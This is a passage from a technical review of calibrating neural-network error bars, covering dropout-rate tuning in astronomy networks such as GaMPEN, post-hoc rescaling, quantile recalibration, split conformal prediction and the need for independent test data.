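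### The same method on other lenses and on galaxies

Pearson, Maresca and colleagues (2021), in *Strong lens modelling*, applied the procedure to simulated lenses as the Euclid space telescope would see them. Their network had six convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, with dropout after each. They trained and tested it at different dropout rates, measured coverage on 10,000 images and chose 5%. Each network took less than two hours to train on a graphics processor, so a search over ten rates would fit into a day. They used only 100 passes per image, which is too few to locate the ends of a 99.7% interval directly, but they calculated their intervals as one, two and three times the predicted standard deviation instead.

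The choice of 5% is close to the 3% chosen in the earlier study. Perreault Levasseur and colleagues tested no rates between 3% and 10%, so a finer search might have led them to a rate even closer to 5%.

Pearson and colleagues also used the error bars in a conventional lens-fitting program, which took the network's predictions as starting estimates. The program's errors were 27% lower than without these estimates when it searched a range of arbitrary fixed width around each one, and 37% lower when the network's error bars set the ranges. Each figure has a reported uncertainty of 11 points, so the advantage of using the error bars is not certain. Doubling the error bars gave worse results overall, which is some independent evidence that they were not much too small.

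Researchers tuned GaMPEN, the Galaxy Morphology Posterior Estimation Network, in the same way but chose far lower rates. It takes an image of a galaxy and estimates the share of light that comes from the central bulge, the radius that contains half the light, and the total brightness, or flux. In 2022 its developers tried rates from zero to 20% on simulated galaxies and chose 0.07% (0.0007). They later tuned it again on real images from Hyper Suprime-Cam, a camera on the Subaru telescope in Hawaii, and chose 0.04% for the nearest galaxies and 0.02% for two more distant groups.

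In *Complete Multi-Band Structural Characterization for 10 Million Galaxies in the Hyper Suprime-Cam*, Sarkar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) extended the work to further colour filters. They retrained the existing networks on a small sample of galaxies for each new combination of distance and filter. They chose the learning rate, momentum and batch size by the loss on the validation set. With these fixed, they searched dropout rates from 0.001% to 0.1% and kept the one with the best coverage on the validation galaxies. They ran each galaxy through the network 500 times.

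The table shows coverage on separate test galaxies, using measurements from a conventional fitting program as the true values. The letters g, r and i denote the green, red and near-infrared filters. The nominal coverage levels are 68.27%, 95.45% and 99.73%.

| Galaxies and filter | Dropout rate | Bulge share, 68% level | Radius, 68% level | Flux, 68% level | Average, 68% level | Average, 95% level | Average, 99.7% level |
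|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, r | 0.006% | 72.1% | 70.3% | 73.8% | 72.1% | 95.7% | 98.7% |
| Near, i | 0.01% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 74.7% | 73.1% | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Middle, g | 0.02% | 74.4% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 72.4% | 96.4% | 99.1% |
| Middle, i | 0.008% | 75.9% | 69.7% | 77.3% | 74.3% | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| Far, g | 0.02% | 66.2% | 70.7% | 86.9% | 74.6% | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Far, r | 0.04% | 68.4% | 78.5% | 70.5% | 72.4% | 96.9% | 99.0% |

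At the 68% level, average coverage is about 4 to 6 points too high in all six samples. Most of the test sets contain roughly 2,100 galaxies, which gives a standard error of about one point for each output, so the excess is real. Sarkar and colleagues correctly describe the error bars as conservative at this level. The 99.7% intervals, however, are too narrow. They miss between 0.9% and 1.8% of cases, three to seven times the nominal 0.27%.

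A lower dropout rate would reduce the excess coverage at the 68% level but leave more true values outside the widest intervals. The chosen rates may therefore be compromises between levels that no single rate can match. Sarkar and colleagues recognise that the errors have heavier tails than the predicted distributions and suggest reweighting the samples if an application needs near-perfect coverage.

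The coverage of 86.9% for the flux of distant galaxies in the g filter is the clearest failure. If the errors were Gaussian, the error bars would be about 1.5 times too large and the 95% interval would cover 99.7% of cases. It actually covers 97.8%, so shrinking the error bars by a constant factor would not correct the coverage at every level. This sample was also difficult because, at that distance, the filter picks up light that galaxies emitted close to the ultraviolet, where clumps of young stars hide the bulge and disk. The predictions scattered widely around the reference values, and Sarkar and colleagues left the measurements out of the public catalogue.

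### Searching for the rate together with other settings

The astronomers tuned the dropout rate with everything else fixed. Amouzou and Lee searched over the dropout rate, the weight decay and the interval multiplier together. The multiplier is the number of standard deviations the interval extends on each side of the prediction, normally 1.96 for a 95% interval. They tested the search on simulated maps of four types of terrain, with 25 repeats for each type, using 20,000 locations for training and 5,000 for testing.

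The search works as follows:

1. Train a small network for every pair of dropout rate and weight decay on a grid. The rates run from 10% to 90% and the weight decay from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹.
2. For each network, calculate the interval score with multipliers from 1 to 10. This needs no further training.
3. Treat every combination as a point in a three-dimensional box and divide the box into smaller ones.
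4. Rate each box by its average score and by the share of its points that beat a conventional Bayesian spatial model.
5. Keep dividing boxes while the rating improves, and combine those that do well across the repeats.

The result is a region of good settings, which is less likely to be a fluke than the single best point on a grid. Amouzou and Lee compared three ways of including noise in the error bar:

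| Noise in the error bar | Preferred dropout rate | Preferred multiplier | Coverage of the 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the spread of the passes | 10–15% | 3.8–6.1 | 90–95% |
| One constant level | 10–55% | 1.0–4.4 | 90–97% |
| Predicted for each input | 10–15%, in one case up to 25% | 1.6–2.1 | 95–99% |

Networks that predicted their own noise did best. Their interval scores were better than the Bayesian model's in ten of twelve configurations, and their multipliers were close to the textbook value.

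Amouzou and Lee conclude that these networks need only modest dropout. But their preferred range starts at 10%, the lowest rate on their grid. The best rate could be 3% or 0.1%, which they did not test, so their result is better read as an upper limit.

The preferred weight decay typically varies by several powers of ten within one configuration. The error bars therefore seem less sensitive to weight decay than to the dropout rate, at least while the decay is small. This weakens Amouzou and Lee's own objection to tuning the dropout rate with weight decay fixed, though only for networks of this kind.

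Amouzou and Lee also repeated the search with the CRPS in place of the interval score, calculating it directly from the passes, with no multiplier to adjust. For networks without a predicted noise term, the best dropout rate rose to between 35% and 55% in all eight configurations with the richer sets of spatial inputs. They attribute this to the missing multiplier, which left a high dropout rate as the only way to widen the predictive distribution. The best rate for the same networks on the same data can thus be near 10% or near 50%, depending on the score and on what else the search can change.

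### Can one rate calibrate several outputs?

The lensing network has eight outputs with three coverage levels each, and one dropout rate is unlikely to meet all 24 targets. The measured coverages show that it does not.

Perreault Levasseur and colleagues suggest, but did not test, splitting the last few layers into branches, one per output, each with its own dropout rate. A full search over four rates for eight branches would have 65,536 combinations. To reduce computation, one could train just four networks, each with a single rate in all its branches, and pick the best rate for each output. A fifth network would then combine those rates. Its coverage would need checking again, because the branches share the earlier layers and influence each other during training. Dropout in those shared layers would still add spread to every output.

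In the table of lensing results, coverage for ellipticity and shear is too low at all three levels (68.3%, 95.5% and 99.7%), so a higher dropout rate should help. For the size of the ring, coverage is too high at 68.3%, exactly right at 95.5% and too low at 99.7%. Lowering the rate would improve coverage at the 68.3% level but worsen it at the other two.

GaMPEN's loss includes the full covariance matrix of its three outputs, so the network learns how their errors are correlated as well as how large they are. Sarkar and colleagues call this essential for calibrating all three at once. In the 2022 tests, a version that predicted only the three variances had substantially different coverages across outputs at the same dropout rate. Using a separate network for each output gave lower accuracy overall.

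Even with the covariance matrix, coverage differs between the outputs by up to 10 points at the 68% level, and by 21 points for distant galaxies in the g filter. The order of the outputs also changes between samples. Flux has the highest coverage of the three in four samples but the lowest in the middle-distance g sample. The objection is therefore correct in principle, but an astronomer can still use one dropout rate for the lensing outputs if error bars that are 15% too wide or too narrow are acceptable, though not if each output must be right within a few percent.

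### Does the tuned spread still measure model uncertainty?

Another objection is that tuning corrects the total error bar but makes its epistemic part meaningless, because coverage depends only on the total. If the real squared error is 5 and the network predicts a noise variance of 4, the tuned spread will have a variance of about 1. If another network makes equally large errors but predicts a noise variance of 4.9, its tuned spread will have a variance of about 0.1. This spread is smaller only because the predicted noise accounts for more of the error, not because there is less uncertainty about the second network's weights.

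The lensing study's account supports this. Perreault Levasseur and colleagues say that the predicted noise grows to cover the network's errors, so the epistemic part captures the network's error in estimating its own uncertainty. On that reading, the spread is whatever the predicted noise leaves unexplained, which is not the usual meaning of epistemic uncertainty.

Amouzou and Lee's results show how large this remainder can be. Without a noise term, the intervals needed multipliers of 3.8 to 6.1 instead of 1.96. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, the spread supplied only a tenth to a quarter of the variance they required. The search with the CRPS indicates that a much higher dropout rate could have made up the difference, but the resulting large "epistemic" variance would have consisted mostly of noise in the data.

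GaMPEN's dropout rates are also low enough to raise doubt about whether dropout affects the error bars. At a rate of 0.006%, a layer of 4,096 units drops none of them in nearly four passes out of five, although a layer with a million values still drops about 60 per pass. Sarkar and colleagues found that coverage fell below nominal at still lower rates, so the spread between passes was contributing to the total uncertainty, regardless of what it measured.

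The objection does not apply to every use of the spread. With the weights fixed, changing a low dropout rate multiplies the spread for all inputs by roughly the same factor. The ranking of inputs by spread stays the same, so those with a relatively large spread may still be the ones the network knows least about. Tuning does not affect whether the spread carries this information, so users have to test for it separately, for example by checking whether the spread shrinks with more training data.

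Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, studied networks that predict the energies of carbon structures and the forces on their atoms. They used a dropout rate of 10% in all three hidden layers, and did not choose settings on a validation set or correct the spread of the predictions. They compared dropout with three other ways of producing 100 different networks: resampling the training data, changing the random starting weights, and saving the network at different stages of training. They then predicted properties outside the training data, such as vibrations in the crystal.

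The estimated uncertainty often levelled off or shrank while the errors grew. Choosing the dropout rate by coverage on familiar structures would have changed the size of the dropout spread, but it would probably not have made a shrinking spread grow. This problem matters to anyone who uses the epistemic uncertainty to recognise unfamiliar inputs or decide where to collect more data, but not to users who only need correct intervals for cases like those in the validation set.

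### Why a rate cannot be copied

The selected rates differ by a factor of up to 2,500:

| Network and data | Rates tried | Rate chosen |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, simulated lenses (2017) | 1%, 3%, 10%, 20% | 3% |
| Six convolutional layers, simulated lenses (2021) | Several | 5% |
| GaMPEN, simulated galaxies (2022) | 0 to 20% | 0.07% |
| GaMPEN, survey images, first filters (2023) | 0.001% to 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.04% |
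| GaMPEN, survey images, further filters (2026) | 0.001% to 0.1% | 0.006% to 0.04% |
| Small networks with predicted noise, simulated maps (2026) | 10% to 90% | 10% to 15% |

According to the formula for a single linear output, lowering the dropout rate from 3% to 0.006% without changing the weights would make the spread 23 times smaller. Swapping the rates of AlexNet and GaMPEN would therefore leave AlexNet with almost no epistemic uncertainty and give GaMPEN a very large amount.

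Part of the difference comes from the number of dropout layers. GaMPEN applies dropout before each of its 16 main layers, while the network of Pearson and colleagues has six dropout layers. If each layer added the same relative variance, this would explain a factor of less than three. Most of the gap must have other causes, including how each network divides its prediction among its units and how much of the error its predicted noise already accounts for.

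The tuned dropout rate can vary even when the network design stays the same. For the nearest galaxies, GaMPEN's rate was 0.04% in the g filter, 0.01% in the i filter and 0.006% in the r filter. The highest rate is nearly seven times the lowest, although the galaxies came from the same survey and the network had the same layers. Some of this difference could be chance, because the validation sets may be too small to determine each rate precisely.

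Amouzou and Lee took their preferred settings from one type of simulated terrain and applied them unchanged to satellite measurements of land temperature with similar spatial patterns. The 95% intervals of networks with predicted noise covered 95.5% to 98.0% of cases on the simulated data and 98.6% to 99.1% on the satellite data, where they missed about 1% of cases instead of 5%. The copied settings did not give calibrated error bars, but they were still useful, since the networks' interval score was less than half that of the Bayesian model, whose intervals were even wider.

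An earlier result is more useful for deciding which dropout rates to search than for choosing the rate itself. The 2022 GaMPEN paper searched rates from zero to 20%. Later work with GaMPEN searched only between 0.001% and 0.1%, but still trained and checked new networks for every sample.

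## Rescaling error bars after training

Tuning the dropout rate on a validation set requires training a new network for every candidate rate. Correcting the error bars of a single trained network with a simple rule fitted on a calibration set takes much less computation. Three such rules are common. Single-factor scaling multiplies every error bar by the same number, quantile recalibration replaces each nominal frequency with the observed one, and split conformal prediction sets the interval width from a quantile of held-out errors.

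### One factor for every error bar

Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020), in *Well-Calibrated Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning*, multiplied the total error bar from Monte Carlo dropout by a factor s and chose s by the Gaussian likelihood. Replacing σ with sσ in the negative log-likelihood and averaging over the n calibration cases gives

$$L(s)=\log s+\frac{1}{2s^2}\,\overline{z^2}+\text{constant}$$

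where z is the normalised error and the bar denotes the average. The derivative with respect to s is 1/s minus the average of z² divided by s³. It is zero when

$$s^2=\overline{z^2}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The best scaling factor, s, is the square root of the mean squared normalised error. Suppose four calibration cases have normalised errors of 0.5, −2, 1 and 3. Their squares average 3.56, so s is about 1.9 and every error bar should be nearly twice as wide. Without the largest error, the squares average 1.75 and s is about 1.3.

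One case has less influence in a realistic calibration set, but outliers still matter. For Gaussian errors, the standard error of the scaling factor s is about 5% with 200 cases and 2% with 1,000. If one of 200 otherwise well-calibrated cases has an error ten times its error bar, rescaling widens every error bar by about 22%.

Scaling makes the mean squared normalised error on the calibration set exactly 1, however bad the original error bars were, so testing whether the correction worked requires other data.

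The calibration data must also be new to the network. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) found that large networks, which can fit every training point exactly, predict variances near zero unless the variances are rescaled on held-out data. With this rescaling, many existing training methods gave good error bars.

### Results on medical images

Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, tested the factor on four tasks with three network designs each. They measured the average gap between the squared error and the stated variance, in bins of stated variance. The outputs ran from 0 to 1, and the gaps are in percent. Each cell gives the fitted factor, followed by the gap on test images before and after scaling:

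| Task | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-201 | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tumour cells in breast tissue | 2.37: 0.49 → 0.20 | 1.33: 0.11 → 0.15 | 1.77: 0.46 → 0.17 |
| Age from hand scans | 1.40: 0.28 → 0.06 | 2.54: 0.31 → 0.05 | 3.98: 0.30 → 0.12 |
| Position of a surgical instrument | 3.50: 0.04 → 0.04 | 2.57: 0.04 → 0.04 | 1.79: 0.06 → 0.04 |
| Position and angle of a needle | 2.14: 0.17 → 0.02 | 1.26: 0.04 → 0.02 | 1.94: 0.12 → 0.01 |

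All twelve scaling factors are above 1, so every network was overconfident before rescaling. Rescaling shrank the gap in nine cases, left it unchanged in two and widened it slightly in one. The factor for hand scans ranges from 1.40 to 3.98 depending on the network, so a factor transfers between networks no better than a dropout rate does.

For age estimation with DenseNet-201, the 90% intervals contained only about half of the true values before rescaling. If the errors are Gaussian, the error bars were too small by a factor of 2.4, which is close to the fitted scaling factor of 2.54.

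On the instrument task, a gap of 0.04% is about as large as the ResNet's mean squared error, so its scaled error bars still fitted the test images poorly.

After scaling, the 99% intervals contained about 99% of the true values in every case, but some intervals at lower confidence levels became too wide. Laves and colleagues suspect that the cause is small calibration sets and non-Gaussian errors. Heavy-tailed errors would produce this pattern, because a few large errors increase the scaling factor applied to every prediction.

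Training could also have stopped before the network began to overfit. In one example, this would have kept the variance about right but made the predictions less accurate. Laves and colleagues therefore prefer to train for accuracy and correct the error bars afterwards.

### Mapping nominal frequencies to observed ones

A single factor cannot narrow the 68% intervals and widen the 99% intervals at the same time. Quantile recalibration, the method of Kuleshov and colleagues, can, because it corrects each level separately:

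1. For each calibration case, find the level at which the true value fell in the predicted distribution. A true value exactly at the predicted 95% quantile has a level of 0.95.
2. For each level p, calculate the fraction of cases whose level is p or lower. This is the observed frequency R(p).
3. Fit a curve that never decreases through these points, for example by isotonic regression.
4. For a new case, replace every predicted probability p with R(p).

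If only 80 of 100 true values fall below the predicted 95% quantile, the method relabels that quantile as the 80% quantile. To find the corrected 90% quantile, a user looks for the predicted quantile that 90% of true values fall below. If the error bars are Gaussian and half the right size, that is the predicted 99.5% quantile.

The map can also correct a constant bias. If all predictions are one error bar too high, half the true values fall below the predicted 16% quantile, so the map makes this quantile the new median. A single scaling factor would only widen the intervals around the wrong centre.

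The correction has a limit if the distribution consists only of sampled values. *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (2026) applies a related method to quantiles of dropout passes, trying a series of nominal levels on a calibration set and keeping the one with the right coverage. But no quantile of the samples lies outside their range. If even the full range covers only 80% of the true values, changing the level cannot produce a 95% interval, whereas a scaling factor can widen the range.

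Kuleshov and colleagues tested their map on eight standard datasets, using networks with a dropout rate of 50%. On all eight, the map reduced the calibration error, for instance from 0.205 to 0.017 on one and from 0.163 to 0.065 on another, and left it lower than with concrete dropout or a deep ensemble. However, they fitted the map on the training data, against their own advice, because they saw no significant overfitting. Doing the same would be risky for larger networks like those of Jordahn and colleagues, whose errors on training data are a poor guide to their errors on new data.

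Levi and colleagues used random error bars to show that a calibration curve can follow the diagonal after this correction even if the error bars are unrelated to the errors.

### A factor and a map on the same network

The photon-pileup study compared both corrections on one network. *Machine learning methods for spectroscopic information recovery under ultrafast photon pileup* concerns detectors in which many photons arrive too close together to separate in time. The network estimates what fraction of the deposited energy came from the signal and not the background. Its designers fitted each correction on half of the 30,000 validation pulses and tested it on the other half:

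| Correction | Average gap between nominal and observed coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| One factor, 5.7 | 0.15 |
| Isotonic map | 0.05 |

The map did clearly better, and with 15,000 test pulses the difference is not due to chance. But the comparison favours it, because the map adjusts exactly the frequencies being measured.

The rescaling factor raised the average error bar from 0.035 to about 0.20, although the root mean squared error was 0.145. A factor of 4.1 would have made the average error bar equal to the root mean squared error. The factor may have been larger because the error bars contained no term for noise in the data, so scaling up the dropout spread also had to account for that noise.

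Suppose, for example, that the noise has a standard deviation of 2 for every case, and that the dropout spread, which correctly measures the remaining uncertainty, is 0.5 for half the cases and 1 for the others. The real errors have nearly equal standard deviations, 2.06 and 2.24. The mean squared normalised error is 11, so the scaling factor is its square root, 3.3, and the error bars become 1.66 and 3.32. Their average is 2.49, larger than the root mean squared error of 2.15. The 68.3% intervals cover 58% of cases in the first group and 86% in the second. Adding the noise variance to the squared dropout spread would correct the error bars in both groups, which no single scaling factor can do.

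More flexible corrections do not always work better. Laves and colleagues also tried a small neural network as the correction. It did about as well as the single factor on three of their tasks, but on the tumour data, which had only 600 calibration images, it raised the gap for DenseNet-201 from 0.11 to 0.36.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction replaces the Gaussian assumption with a count. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version that works with any error bar:

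1. Set aside n labelled calibration cases and choose a nominal level 1 − α.
2. For each case, divide the absolute error by the stated error bar. This is the score, |y − μ|/σ.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this score q.
4. For a new case, use the interval from μ − qσ to μ + qσ.

The four normalised errors from the earlier example give scores of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, in order. For a 60% interval, k is 3 and q is 2. For an 80% interval, k is 4 and q is 3. For a 90% interval, k would be 5, but there are only four scores, so the interval is infinitely long. A finite interval requires at least 9 calibration cases at the 90% level, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

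The method also chooses a scaling factor, but a separate one for each coverage level. It can therefore narrow the 68% intervals and widen the 99.7% ones, as the galaxy network GaMPEN needed.

If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable and no scores are tied, then

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{the interval contains } y)\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The proof uses only the rank of the new case's score among the n calibration scores. Because the cases are exchangeable, all n + 1 possible ranks are equally likely. The interval contains the true value exactly when the rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). The proof does not assume that the network is accurate or that its error bars are sensible.

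The probability in the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. For a q fitted on one particular set, the true coverage can be somewhat above or below the nominal level. At the 90% level, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 3 percentage points with 100 calibration cases and 0.9 with 1,000. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore suggest about 1,000 cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

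The guarantee does not extend to individual inputs or groups. In the earlier example, using the same interval width for clean and noisy signals can satisfy the guarantee even though the intervals are too wide for the clean signals and too narrow for the noisy ones.

Exchangeability fails if the new data come from a different source, although weighted conformal prediction can correct for some kinds of distribution shift. Reusing the calibration set for other steps can also break exchangeability. *ToxLens* (2026), a study of predicting molecular toxicity, treats its 95% level as a target rather than an exact guarantee because it used the same validation data to select the network, scale its outputs and calibrate the prediction sets.

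### What the guarantee costs in width

Dividing by a good error bar makes the intervals more useful, because without the division every interval at a given level has the same width. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) uses the dropout spread as the divisor for networks that simulate physical systems, so the intervals widen where the dropout passes disagree. This requires repeated passes for each prediction but only one stored network. In *CLAPS*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) added an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to the predicted noise level in the divisor and obtained modestly narrower intervals at nearly the same coverage.

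High nominal levels can be expensive on small datasets. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) includes these results for predicting the strength of concrete from 1,030 samples, with a quarter of the training data reserved for calibration:

| Nominal level | Laplace approximation (a Bayesian method): coverage | Width | Split conformal: coverage | Width |
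|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.3% | 15.5 | 89.9% | 19.2 |
| 95% | 93.5% | 18.5 | 95.0% | 24.5 |
| 99% | 97.4% | 24.3 | 99.1% | 42.1 |

The conformal intervals have the right coverage at all three levels. At 99%, however, they are 73% wider than the Bayesian intervals, which missed 2.6% of cases instead of 1%. Some of the extra width may come from the smaller training set, since cases reserved for calibration cannot be used to fit the network.

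If the network predicts quantiles instead of a standard deviation, the score is the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the predicted interval, counted as negative if the value lies inside. The correction then moves both ends of every interval outward or inward by the same amount. Angelopoulos and Bates prefer this version where possible, because the width needed for a given coverage level may not be proportional to the standard deviation.

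### A comparison on 57 datasets

In *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) compared correcting predictions after training to penalizing miscalibration during training. They used 57 tabular datasets with between 135 and 50,000 examples and reserved 15% of each for calibration. Their networks predicted either a mixture of three Gaussians or 64 quantiles.

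Corrections after training gave significantly better average calibration than the penalties for every type of network, but a worse CRPS for the mixture networks. This difference arose partly because Dheur and Ben Taieb chose each penalty's strength so that the CRPS on the validation set rose by no more than 10%, but set no such limit for the corrections. For the quantile networks, the conformal correction beat the penalties on both measures. Combining a correction with a penalty did not significantly improve calibration and made the scores worse.

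Building the map by connecting the calibration points with straight lines significantly raised the negative log-likelihood, while a smooth curve improved calibration without a large increase. This is because the corrected density equals the original density multiplied by the slope of the map, and with straight lines the slope jumps according to how close neighbouring calibration points happen to be. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, these jumps add about 0.42 to the expected negative log-likelihood. More calibration data do not help, because the relative variation in the gaps between points stays the same. The straight-line map may still give good intervals, but the smooth map is better for anyone who needs a density.

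Dheur and Ben Taieb also proved that quantile recalibration is a special case of conformal prediction if the observed frequency is the count divided by n + 1 instead of n. The conformal guarantee then holds for the one-sided intervals below each quantile, but only approximately if the recalibration map is smoothed or interpolated. Dheur and Ben Taieb suggest that this connection explains why both methods calibrated so well.

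### Adding dropout to a finished network

Rescaling also makes error bars possible for a network trained without dropout. In *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023) insert dropout layers into the trained network and run repeated passes. For each candidate dropout rate, they calculate the best scale factor on a validation set, then keep the rate with the lowest negative log-likelihood after scaling.

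The method depends on the scaling because the network was not trained with missing units. Its predictions tend to get worse as the dropout rate rises, so only low rates are usable, and these give far too small a spread. According to the formula for a single linear output, a rate of 0.1% gives about a tenth of the spread of a 10% rate with the same weights. Using the 0.1% rate and multiplying the error bars by about ten restores the width while leaving the predictions almost unchanged.

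On eight standard datasets, the unscaled likelihood was poor at the lowest dropout rates, but the scaled likelihood was much more stable. Dropout inserted after training also gave more accurate predictions on average than dropout during training. This may not hold for larger networks, because Ledda and colleagues used only 50 or 100 hidden units, and training such small networks with dropout made them underfit.

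Ledda and colleagues' second test was counting people in surveillance images, with five datasets and rates from 0.1% to 1%. Scaling greatly improved the likelihood, but the average gap between nominal and observed coverage was still above 0.3 in most cases, about as bad as for the photon-pileup network before any correction. They then adjusted the factor until the gaps above and below the diagonal averaged out to zero across all levels. This brought the calibration curves much closer to the diagonal while reducing the likelihood only slightly. The factor chosen by likelihood can give poor coverage like this when a few cases have a tiny spread and a large error, because their normalised errors dominate the average.

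### Rescaling compared with tuning the dropout rate

| | Tuning the dropout rate | One factor | Quantile map | Split conformal, scaled by error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks to train | One per candidate rate | None beyond the first | None beyond the first | None beyond the first |
| Effect on the prediction | Can change its accuracy | None | Mean can stay, median may move | None |
| Can narrow error bars whose predicted noise is too large | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
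| Can correct each nominal level separately | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can remove a constant bias | No | No | Yes | No |

Searching over ten dropout rates takes ten training runs, while a correction takes only one set of passes over the calibration cases and a short calculation. But the correction requires labelled data that could otherwise have been used for training.

Rescaling can also adjust each output separately, which a single dropout rate cannot do. In the 2017 lensing study, for example, the error bars would need to be multiplied by 0.87 for the size of the ring and by 1.14 for one component of the shear to correct their coverage at the 68.3% level, assuming Gaussian errors. Narrowing the ring's error bars would worsen their coverage at the two higher levels, but using a separate conformal factor for each level would avoid this.

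Unlike rescaling by a common factor, tuning the dropout rate can change the balance between predicted noise and dropout spread. Suppose one case has a noise variance of 4 and a spread variance of 0.2, for a total of 4.2, and another has 3.8 and 0.6, for a total of 4.4. At a tenth of the dropout rate, with the same weights, the totals become about 4.02 and 3.86, so the first case now looks more uncertain than the second.

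Multiplying all error bars by the same factor does not change their order, so a user who sends the cases with the largest error bars to an expert would still send the same ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports the same limitation for networks that outline objects in images, where scaling the predicted probabilities did not help to choose which pixels to refer for review. Scaling can change which cases are referred if the user applies a fixed limit, such as referring every case with an error bar above 5 mm.

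In the medical-imaging study, Laves and colleagues found that rejecting the most uncertain images lowered the error more steadily with scaled dropout than with an ensemble, and they attributed this to the ensemble's poorer calibration. But ranking the images by the unscaled dropout error bars would have given the same order of rejection, so the advantage must come from how dropout ranked the images, not from the scaling.

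A correction can repair the order of the error bars without retraining the predictor only if it uses information about the input. One option is to use a separate factor for each known group, such as clean and noisy signals. Jordahn and colleagues instead fit a new variance output on held-out data. It uses the values in the network's intermediate layers and leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The final layers may have discarded information that matters only for the size of the error, and the earlier layers may still contain it. On eight molecular properties from the QM9 collection, this method gave a better likelihood than any of the networks that had learned the mean and variance together.

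## Keeping the final check independent of the tuning

After tuning or rescaling, a developer usually measures coverage on held-out data, finds it close to the nominal level, and concludes that users can trust the error bars. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The held-out data did not influence the choice of the dropout rate or the correction.
2. The held-out cases are independent of the training cases and of one another.
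3. The labels are the true values.
4. Coverage that is right on average is also right for the case at hand.
5. The data in use resemble the held-out data.

The mixture of clean and noisy signals showed how the fourth premise can fail, and a distribution shift breaks the fifth. The first three premises concern the check itself, and when one of them fails, the measured coverage can still look perfect.

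### Coverage that restates its target

Suppose a developer tries five dropout rates, gets coverage of 62%, 65%, 68%, 71% and 74% on 200 validation cases, and keeps the network with 68% because it is closest to the target. This match is little evidence of calibration, because when candidates are three points apart, one will nearly always fall within 1.5 points of the target. The standard error of the 68% figure is 3.3 points, so the true coverage may be about six points higher or lower.

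If the developer instead selects for small errors or narrow intervals, the bias is toward error bars that are too small. Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2021), in *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks*, warn that intervals may be too narrow unless the noise is estimated on different data from those used for tuning. For example, suppose ten equally good networks each have a true mean squared error of 1. Measured on 200 cases, each network's value has a standard error of 0.10, and the lowest of ten independent values will average about 0.85. Error bars based on 0.85 are 8% too small, and their 68.3% intervals cover only 64% of cases. The effect is smaller for real networks because they tend to fail on the same cases.

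The simulations by Calvo-Pardo and colleagues have a related problem, because they estimated the noise variance from the squared errors on 300 test cases and then measured coverage on the same cases. Intervals built this way cover roughly the right share of those cases however poor the model is. The coverage of their own ensemble stayed close to nominal at every dropout rate from 0.5% to 20%, which they present as a strength. But its mean squared error rose by 40% to 50% over that range, and the noise estimate rose with it. For Monte Carlo dropout, they added the spread of predictions across passes to a noise estimate that already included all the error. At a 20% dropout rate, the resulting 90% intervals missed almost no cases.

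Conformal prediction loses its coverage guarantee if someone calibrates several models and keeps the one with the narrowest intervals. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) explains that the choice depends on the calibration cases but not on the new case, so they are no longer exchangeable. With 100 calibration cases and ten equally good models whose errors are independent, the narrowest 90% intervals would cover only about 85% of new cases. One remedy is to include the new case in the selection. Another is to select the model on separate data, which meets the requirement in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) that the selection rule be independent of the calibration data.

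The two astronomy studies differ on this point. Perreault Levasseur and colleagues compared four dropout rates on 1,000 simulated images and reported the coverage of the best one without describing a further test set. This probably did little harm. Choosing among four rates could bring the average coverage close to nominal, but it could hardly fit all eight outputs at once, so the coverage of each output is still informative. A separate check would also have been easy, because the simulator could have produced another 1,000 images.

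Sarkar and colleagues used 70% of their labelled galaxies for training, 15% for choosing settings (the validation set) and 15% for testing. They point out that coverage on the test galaxies is an independent check, because those galaxies played no part in choosing the settings. For the nearest galaxies in the r filter, they describe the match on the validation set as close, whereas coverage on the test set was nearly four percentage points too high at the 68% level.

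### Training, tuning, rescaling and testing

A developer who both tunes the dropout rate and rescales the error bars needs four sets of data. With 10,000 labelled cases, a reasonable division would be:

| Set | Cases | Purpose | Effect of having too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 7,000 | Fit the weights | Less accurate predictions |
| Validation | 1,000 | Choose the dropout rate | A choice that depends partly on chance |
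| Calibration | 1,000 | Fit the scaling factor, quantile map or conformal width | An unstable correction |
| Test | 1,000 | Measure the final coverage | A large standard error (1.5 points here, at the 68.3% level) |

If the developer looks at the test result, changes the dropout rate and tests again, the test set is no longer independent. It has become a second validation set, and the developer needs new test data to check the final network.

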